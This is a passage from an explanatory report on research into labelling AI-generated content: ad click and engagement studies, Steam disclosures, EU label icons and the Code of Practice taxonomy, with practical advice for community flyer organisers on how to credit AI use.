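Researchers at New York University and Emory University measured clicks on shampoo advertisements they placed on Google's display network, which shows banners on websites and in apps. Without a label, advertisements made entirely with AI drew 19% more clicks than those by human designers. When the researchers disclosed the use of AI, the click rate was about 31.5% lower than for unlabelled human-made advertisements, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

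The label's own effect may have been larger. If both figures refer to the same AI-made advertisements, then for every 100 clicks on a human-made advertisement, the AI-made version drew 119 without a label and about 69 with one. The label would then have reduced clicks on the AI-made version by about 42%.

This is the strongest evidence that a label can change behaviour, but it comes from one kind of product on one advertising network. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), disclosure reduced effectiveness "by up to 31.5%", which is the largest reduction rather than a typical one. Advertising networks also use software to decide who sees each advertisement, so different versions may have reached different people.

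The result looks hard to reconcile with the small effects on sharing intentions. One possible explanation is that few people who see a banner click on it. Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising tools, reports click rates of 3.73% for the human-made advertisements and 4.44% for the unlabelled AI-made ones. People who click are often only mildly interested, so even a slight dislike of AI could stop them. A parent who already plans to attend the school fair is much less likely to change their mind because of a label.

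### Likes and sales

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared reactions to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure of AI-generated content mandatory, and also ran online experiments. Their TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Disclosure was associated with about 7–8% fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications. The labels were not randomly assigned, so labelled posts may have differed from other posts in ways that also affected their likes. In the online experiments, disclosure reduced engagement, which makes it more plausible that it reduced likes on TikTok too.

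Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer found a similar pattern when they presented identical posts with and without a label. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that engagement fell substantially when the label described a post as fully AI-generated, and fell significantly less when it described the post as AI-enhanced. A volunteer who wrote a flyer's text and used AI only for the picture therefore has a practical reason to say so. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that lower engagement could discourage people from disclosing AI use at all.

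Sales data are harder to interpret. Steam, an online shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the games released there in 2025 carried a disclosure, and cites an estimate that disclosed games had earned $660 million in total. Many people evidently buy games with an AI disclosure, but the total doesn't show how much those games would have earned without it.

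Reviews of these games have the same problem. In one comparison, the share of positive reviews was 11.9 percentage points lower for games with a disclosure than for games without one. But every game in the comparison group had more than 80% positive reviews, so the group was unusually well liked, and the paper rightly does not attribute the gap to disclosure. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of games that disclosed its use. Some players may have disliked the AI itself, while others may have disliked the game for other reasons and mentioned the disclosure because it was easy to point to.

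### The AI look without a label

People can suspect AI without a label, so researchers need to separate the effect of a label from the effect of style. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied style alone, using advertisements that did not disclose AI use. The data came from Taboola, an advertising company that introduced a free AI image tool in 2023.

Advertisers often run several versions of an advertisement at once. The researchers compared AI-made and human-made pictures that the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. This gave them 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers. They also asked five people to judge whether each picture looked human-made or AI-generated. The click rates were:

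| Who made the picture | Looked human-made, or raters were unsure | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| A person | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Once the researchers compared advertisements within the same campaign, AI-made pictures drew about as many clicks on average as human-made ones. Whether a picture looked AI-made mattered more. In their full model, which also adjusts for features such as colour and contrast, an AI-made picture that raters judged definitely artificial would get about half as many clicks as one they judged definitely human-made. Human-made pictures that looked artificial also drew fewer clicks, but after the adjustments this difference could be due to chance. An artist whose style resembles AI output might therefore lose some customers even without using AI.

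This is weaker evidence about causes than a randomised test would give, because pictures that look AI-made may also be tacky or badly suited to the product in ways the researchers did not measure.

For advertisements meant to sell something, Exner and colleagues found no detectable effect on the share of people who bought after clicking. The advertiser would still sell less if an AI-looking picture drew fewer clicks and the same share of people who clicked went on to buy.

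Strong colours, warm tones and lettering made pictures look more artificial to the raters. Most AI-made flyers have lettering, and many have strong colours, so they may be easier to recognise as AI-made than the average banner. But the tool used Stable Diffusion 2, an old model that often garbled words, and newer generators handle text much better. *AI in disguise* (Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on the same project, reports that pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

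AI-made pictures can also do better than human designs. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which pictures from a carefully designed AI system drew more clicks than those by human designers. A company that sells outings is closer to an event organiser than a shampoo brand is, but the campaign only measured responses to online ads.

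### Whether an AI-looking flyer keeps people away

No published experiment appears to measure attendance, ticket sales or donations after people see a labelled or AI-looking flyer, although critics of AI-made posters have warned cafés and student groups that people will stay away. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred human-written appeals for donations, but that preference doesn't show how much anybody gave.

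The Taboola data are the closest evidence, and they don't suggest that people boycott AI-made pictures. AI-made pictures that looked AI-made were clicked about 7% less often than human-made pictures that didn't (0.62% against 0.67%), and about a fifth less often than AI-made pictures that didn't. An organiser may therefore lose more from using a picture that looks AI-made than from using AI at all.

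A label could affect attendance more or less than it affects clicks. People who want to support local artists may care more about a label on a flyer for a neighbourhood festival than about one on a banner ad for laptops. But people go to a fair because their friends are going or because it is nearby, and the flyer may only remind them of the date.

A residents' association could test this with leaflets. It would print two AI-made designs, one with the default ChatGPT look and one that most people take for human work, each with and without an "AI generated" label. It would deliver the four versions to households at random, and each version would carry its own code for a free drink. Comparing the two unlabelled designs would show the effect of the look, and comparing each design with its labelled copy would show the effect of the label. The label may well matter more on the design that passes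 for human work, because on the other it would only confirm what people already suspect.

This test would need many households. If 5% normally use their code, the association would need about 900 households per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%, and about 28,000 per version for the same chance of detecting a fall to 4.5%. A small town could therefore find out whether an AI-looking flyer halves the number of visitors, but not whether it keeps one in ten away.

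### From chatbots and feeds to printed notices

The chatbot results apply best to printed notices that argue for something, such as a leaflet against a new bypass. Participants could hardly miss the EU icon, and it did not weaken the chatbot's arguments. A small "AI" in the corner of a leaflet is much easier to overlook. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results do not show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made a post. The same caution applies to printed notices. The experiment with written policy messages partly addresses this question for text, but not for pictures.

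The results on sharing and likes apply mainly to the online copy of a flyer, because people can't share a paper copy with one tap and ignoring it leaves no record. The label's wording may matter both online and on paper. In experiments with simulated social media feeds, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. "Picture made with AI" is therefore probably a safer choice for a flyer than "AI" alone.

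The reason an organiser gives for using AI could also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-made news pictures when the stated reason was to protect somebody's privacy than when it was to save money. They still trusted the news organisation less than when it used photographs. Organisers of community events usually cite money, as Oakland First Fridays did. A school that uses a drawn scene to avoid showing pupils' faces has a better reason and could print it beside the label.

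Disclosing persuasive intent would add little to most flyers, because everybody can see that a poster for a fair is meant to attract visitors. It could matter much more for the bypass leaflet if "Concerned Neighbours" turned out to be a front for a company that owns land on the rival route. Readers would then learn more from the company's name than from being told that a chatbot wrote the text. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a model, since it requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor.

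## User tests and surveys on what people notice, understand and want

A label can only influence people who see and understand it. The European Commission's AI Office, which designed the EU icons, relied partly on user tests in several member states to find out whether people did both.

### The tests of the EU icons

Bontcheva and colleagues describe the tests briefly in an annex to the Code. The testers showed participants various icon designs and measured trust, how authentic participants thought the content was, and whether they noticed, recognised and understood each design. Participants noticed all the designs easily, but those that included a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants said that explicit words left less doubt about what they were looking at.

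The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* makes the stronger claim that a text label improved performance "across all measures". Both accounts can be right if the gains on the other measures were small enough to be due to chance. It is also unclear what counts as an improvement in perceived authenticity, since a good label on a deep fake should presumably make the picture seem less authentic.

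Neither account names the countries, gives the number of participants or reports any figures. Readers therefore can't tell whether adding a word raised the share of people who noticed the icon from 60% to 90%, or only from 92% to 95%. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that the findings and methodology would become public, but the full report does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* argues that regulators should require independent tests of labels and publishable results. By that standard, the evidence for the EU icons is still incomplete.

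High noticeability in a test is also weak evidence that people will notice a label on a poster in the street, because test participants know that they have to look. Some participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment even recalled a label they had never seen. Miotto and Helberger, two researchers in the Dutch AlgoSoc programme, pointed out in their feedback on the Code's first draft that people often miss labels outside the laboratory. They cited studies in which people overlooked common warning labels, and recommended testing icons and their wording with users before anyone adopted them.

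"AI generated" seems clearer than "AI" alone, and the extra word is easy for an organiser to add. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), written for web designers, similarly recommends pairing any icon with plain text.

### Ten designs for one message

In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues compared ten label designs that varied in their sentiment, their icon and colour, their position, and how much detail they gave. They randomly assigned 911 people to one of the designs or to a control group, and asked them about social media posts.

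In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, which found no clear effect of labels on engagement, labels significantly affected whether people believed that AI had generated or edited a post, so people understood the basic message. How much they trusted the label varied significantly with its design. Each of the 11 groups had only about 80 people, too few to reveal small differences between designs.

The variation in trust matters for flyers because anyone can type a label. When two notices make the same true statement about a picture, readers may believe one more than the other because of how it looks. An organiser who invents a jokey robot symbol may be less convincing than one who uses the EU icon, although nobody has compared the two in a test.

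Wording matters less if the only aim is to tell people that AI was involved. *More Human or More AI?* cites research in which people consistently associated "AI-generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with AI. Telling people how much of the work AI did is much harder.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

If a committee writes the text of a flyer, illustrates it with an AI-generated picture and puts the label "AI-generated" at the bottom, many readers will probably conclude that AI made the whole flyer.

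The best evidence on how people understand the label "AI-generated" comes from Altay and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines, described in The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*. To find out why the label made readers sceptical, the researchers told some participants it meant that AI had only improved an article's clarity and style, and told others it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label made people sceptical only if they read the stronger definition or no definition. People seem to assume the stronger meaning when they get no explanation, and labels on noticeboards almost never come with one.

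Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) reviewed label research for the group drafting the Code and reached the same conclusion in *Understanding AI transparency*. They argue that a generic label can fail even to inform people, because it gives them a false idea of how the content was made. Readers of a labelled flyer may think a chatbot wrote the text and wonder whether the date is right, even if the committee typed and checked it.

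People who make content expect readers to misunderstand AI labels, and some don't disclose their use of AI for that reason. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator of finance posts for an Instagram magazine who had used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. The creator had not disclosed this because it seemed a minor adjustment, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past.

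For the master's thesis *AI Disclosure Semantics in Visual Design* at the Politecnico di Milano, Medina Galán asked photographers, digital artists and other creators to react to the labels "AI-Generated", "AI-Assisted", "Co-created" and "Made with AI". They feared that with ambiguous terms, the human idea behind a picture would get no recognition. That fear might lead an honest person to leave a label off, but interviews like these can't show how many people do so.

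### The EU icons and a credit line

The European Commission reserves the "generated" icon for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt. The "modified" icon is for existing human-made content, such as a photograph of an empty flat with AI-made furniture added.

Neither description fits the committee's whole flyer, because it contains human-written text and AI created the picture rather than modifying an existing one. The "generated" icon is accurate only if readers understand that it refers to the picture.

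The Commission's third icon, "AI" alone, solves this problem if the organiser adds words to it. The Commission gives the example of a video with the text "voices generated with" followed by the icon. A flyer could similarly carry "picture generated with" and the icon, which is close to an ordinary photo credit. The table compares the two approaches for some plausible flyers. Many of them would need no label under the Act, so the comparison is only about which wording describes them accurately.

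| How people made the flyer | Closest EU icon | Possible credit line |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer typed one prompt and used the result unchanged | "AI generated" | Text and picture made with AI |
| The committee wrote the text, AI drew the picture | "AI" with added words, or "AI generated" on the picture only | Text by the committee, picture by AI |
| A member photographed the hall, AI added a crowd | "AI modified" | Photo by a member, crowd added with AI |
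| A child drew the picture, AI did the lettering | "AI" with added words | Drawing by a pupil, lettering by AI |
| A chatbot drafted the text, the committee rewrote it | "AI" with added words | Text drafted with AI, rewritten by the committee |

The credit line is more informative in every row except perhaps the first. It also credits the people who did the rest of the work, which might ease the fear that Medina Galán's creators expressed. "AI modified" is especially vague because it could mean that AI added one chair or replaced somebody's face. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to state what changed, and have asked a task force to develop common ways to describe the type of AI involvement.

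But people can recognise an icon from further away than a credit line, and they need less time and less knowledge of the local language to take it in. Neither account of the Commission's user tests mentions a credit line, so there is no direct evidence about which one people understand better. An organiser with room for both could put the icon on the picture and the credit line underneath.

### Why the Code lost its fuller taxonomy

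The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, distinguished AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. Miotto and Helberger welcomed the distinction, because readers who see only "AI-generated" may not realise when AI played only a small part.

The drafters then "completely removed" the taxonomy, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (5 March 2026). The Commission gave only general reasons, saying that the new draft was simpler, gave signatories more flexibility, reduced the burden of compliance and took account of written feedback from hundreds of participants and observers.

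Another likely reason is that such categories are hard to apply. A photographer might use AI to reduce noise, extend the background and remove a passer-by in the same picture. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, which analyses the second draft, argues that borderline cases like beauty filters and extended backgrounds need finer categories than "real" and "fake". But with finer categories, the people who write the labels have to make more decisions and can get more of them wrong.

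As a compromise, the final Code keeps "generated" and "modified" versions of the icon but doesn't require signatories to say which applies. A reader who sees only "AI" on a poster learns less than they would have under the first draft.

### When people write the credits themselves

LeeYouk and Karahalios built a trial version of a social media feed in which detailed credits replace a simple label. Anyone who uploads a picture must choose an AI technique from a list. They can also explain the purpose, attach the original picture and mark which areas AI changed. Viewers can open these credits or blur the marked areas. The researchers tested the feed with 15 creators and 15 viewers in the United States, using pictures about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

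The 15 creators each played the editor of an Instagram magazine and worked from descriptions supplied by imaginary reporters, but they still disagreed about what to call the same work. For an entirely AI-generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two "scene extension", two "visual enhancement", one a technique for simulating public figures, and one "audio cleanup", although the picture had no sound. For an AI-enhanced photograph of a gravesite, they chose seven different techniques between them.

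This suggests that the drafters of the Code had good reason to doubt a long list of categories. Some of the confusion may have come from creators using this form for the first time, but a volunteer who labels one flyer a year will always be a beginner. Plain words such as "picture by AI" avoid the problem because there are no categories to learn.

The creators found purpose easier to explain than technique. They could choose what text would cover a blurred area, and in 33 of 45 uploads they showed only the purpose. Seven of the 15 creators found the crediting time-consuming, while 11 thought the effort made them more credible. Eight said that such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. The median creator took about 17 minutes to complete the task, far longer than it would take to make a bake-sale flyer.

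Viewers rated each post on two five-point scales, one for how comfortable they were with the disclosure and one for how far they trusted the picture as authentic. The averages for three pictures with a creator's disclosure were:

| Picture | Comfort with the disclosure | Trust in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| World leader | 3.53 | 1.73 |
| Hypothetical airstrike | 3.40 | 2.47 |
| Gravesite | 3.87 | 3.47 |

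People can approve of a disclosure and still distrust the picture. Ten of the 15 viewers gave at least one post a high score for its disclosure and a low one for authenticity. One explained, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", and said this was true even if the publisher volunteers the information. Low trust is the right response to a picture of an invented airstrike, so in that case the disclosure has worked.

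Twelve of the 15 viewers said they understood how creators had used AI. With so few people, the true share among similar viewers could be from about half to more than nine in ten. People can also say they understand something without being able to answer a question about it correctly.

### Showing how people and AI shared the work

Kusters and colleagues studied the same problem in news articles. They asked ten designers to sketch ways of showing how a journalist and an AI system had divided the work, and collected 69 ideas, 29 static and 40 interactive. They turned these into four prototypes: a written statement, a timeline arranged by role, a timeline arranged by task, and a chatbot that readers could question through a menu.

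In the laboratory, 32 people tried all four prototypes with articles written mostly by a person and articles written mostly by AI. The researchers tracked their eye movements, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them. All four showed roughly how much AI had contributed, but the written statement did this least well. The chatbot gave the most detailed information, and the timelines gave the clearest overview of the steps.

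The layout of the timelines also changed who readers thought had done the work, even though each timeline was accurate. When a person had written most of the article, the timeline arranged by role made AI's contribution look larger. When AI had written most of it, the timeline arranged by task drew attention to the human contribution.

The poor result for written statements may not carry over to a credit line on a flyer. A news article goes through research, drafting, editing and checking, which are hard to summarise in a sentence, while a flyer usually has only words and a picture. The finding about layout probably carries over better. "Text by the committee, picture by AI" gives the two contributions equal space, even if the picture fills most of the sheet and the text is a date and a place. But readers can see those proportions on the flyer, whereas they can't see the stages behind a news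 article.

### What people say they want

Most people who are asked about labels want them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* began with five focus groups, followed by an experiment. CISPA reports that most focus group participants supported AI labels but worried about the lack of common standards, the power labelling could give platforms, and unreliable technology. They saw wrong or missing labels as a major risk that could undermine trust in the whole system.

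Kusters and colleagues cite two larger studies about news. In one, most readers, drawn from six countries, wanted disclosure of news produced by AI "with some human oversight". In the other, readers wanted to know the origin of a text even if a person had reviewed it. So some residents might want to know that a council used a chatbot for its warning about thin ice, even if the council checked the warning well enough to need no label under the AI Act.

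In a 2025 study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, summarised by Miotto and Helberger, many participants wanted a label to say whether AI had made all or only part of an image, and others wanted to know its purpose. Participants in Gamage and colleagues' study asked where an image came from, which software had made it, and which parts AI had altered. A short credit line can answer most of these questions, though few people at a village fair are likely to need the name of the software.

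None of these studies asked about publicity from small businesses or local groups, and answers about news may not apply to it. The word "content" in a survey question can cover both fake war footage and a harmless picture of a gingerbread man. People can also easily agree to labels in general, because the question seldom mentions the work of the volunteers who have to add them or the drawbacks for readers.

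LeeYouk and Karahalios's early interviews hint that the setting affects how people view AI use. Two of the four viewers valued AI because it helped people with limited resources make films, but one of those two preferred human illustrators for news. A third viewer enjoyed playful videos that were clearly artificial, despite concerns about people's livelihoods. Someone might similarly forgive a school for using an AI-made cartoon but expect the local newspaper to pay an illustrator.

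A residents' association could ask its members about particular flyers. It might show them the cartoon gingerbread man and a realistic photograph of a cake table that never existed, and ask of each, "Should the volunteer have said that AI made this picture?" If most people answered no for the cartoon and yes for the photograph, their wishes would be close to the AI Act's rule on deep fakes. If most answered yes for both, they would want to know about the use of AI even when the picture could not deceive them.

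### How well people think they can spot AI

People who are confident that they can recognise AI-made pictures may see less need for labels. The 15 viewers in *Unspectacular Feed* rated their own knowledge of AI highly. Before the test, the researchers showed them three AI-made pictures. Fourteen viewers recognised the one with obvious errors as AI-made, but only eight recognised a photorealistic picture of a person, and only five recognised a satellite image.

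All three pictures were AI-made, so the exercise could not measure how often these viewers would have wrongly accused a human artist of using AI. But it shows how people might become overconfident, since they easily catch the clumsy pictures and never learn about the good ones they missed. Most respondents in the survey of knowledge-sharing sites described earlier were similarly confident.

### When people get the labels they asked for

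Readers want people to be honest about using AI, but their reactions can seem to conflict with that wish. Most of the focus-group participants supported labels, yet in the experiment that followed, labels made people doubt even true claims that had AI-made pictures. Readers also trust people less for admitting that they used AI.

The same thing happens with detail. Miotto and Helberger report that users prefer detailed, layered disclosures because these are more transparent. They also cite a finding by Prajod and colleagues that detailed disclosures can lower trust. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, detailed disclosures about AI in news also made readers check sources more often and led to fewer subscriptions.

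These results do not show that people are mistaken about what they want. Someone may ask for a label to know when to be more careful, and checking sources is a sensible response. But adding the label puts the organiser at a disadvantage, so a survey can show strong demand for labels while most flyers go without one.

Labels may also reduce trust less on ordinary flyers. Helberger and colleagues write that labels lower the perceived quality of news and political content but do not significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light entertainment such as funny videos. A poster for a winter fair is closer to light entertainment than a leaflet about a bypass, which is more like news.

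An organiser can use a small, inexpensive test to find out whether a label misleads people. The committee could show its flyer to ten neighbours for five seconds each, take it away, and ask who wrote the words and who made the picture. If 40% of all readers would misunderstand the label, the chance that all ten neighbours would understand it is under 1%. Ten people are far too few to estimate how many readers want a label or would stay away because of one, but they are enough to reveal a common misunderstanding, such as taking "AI-generated" to mean that a chatbot wrote the committee's own words.
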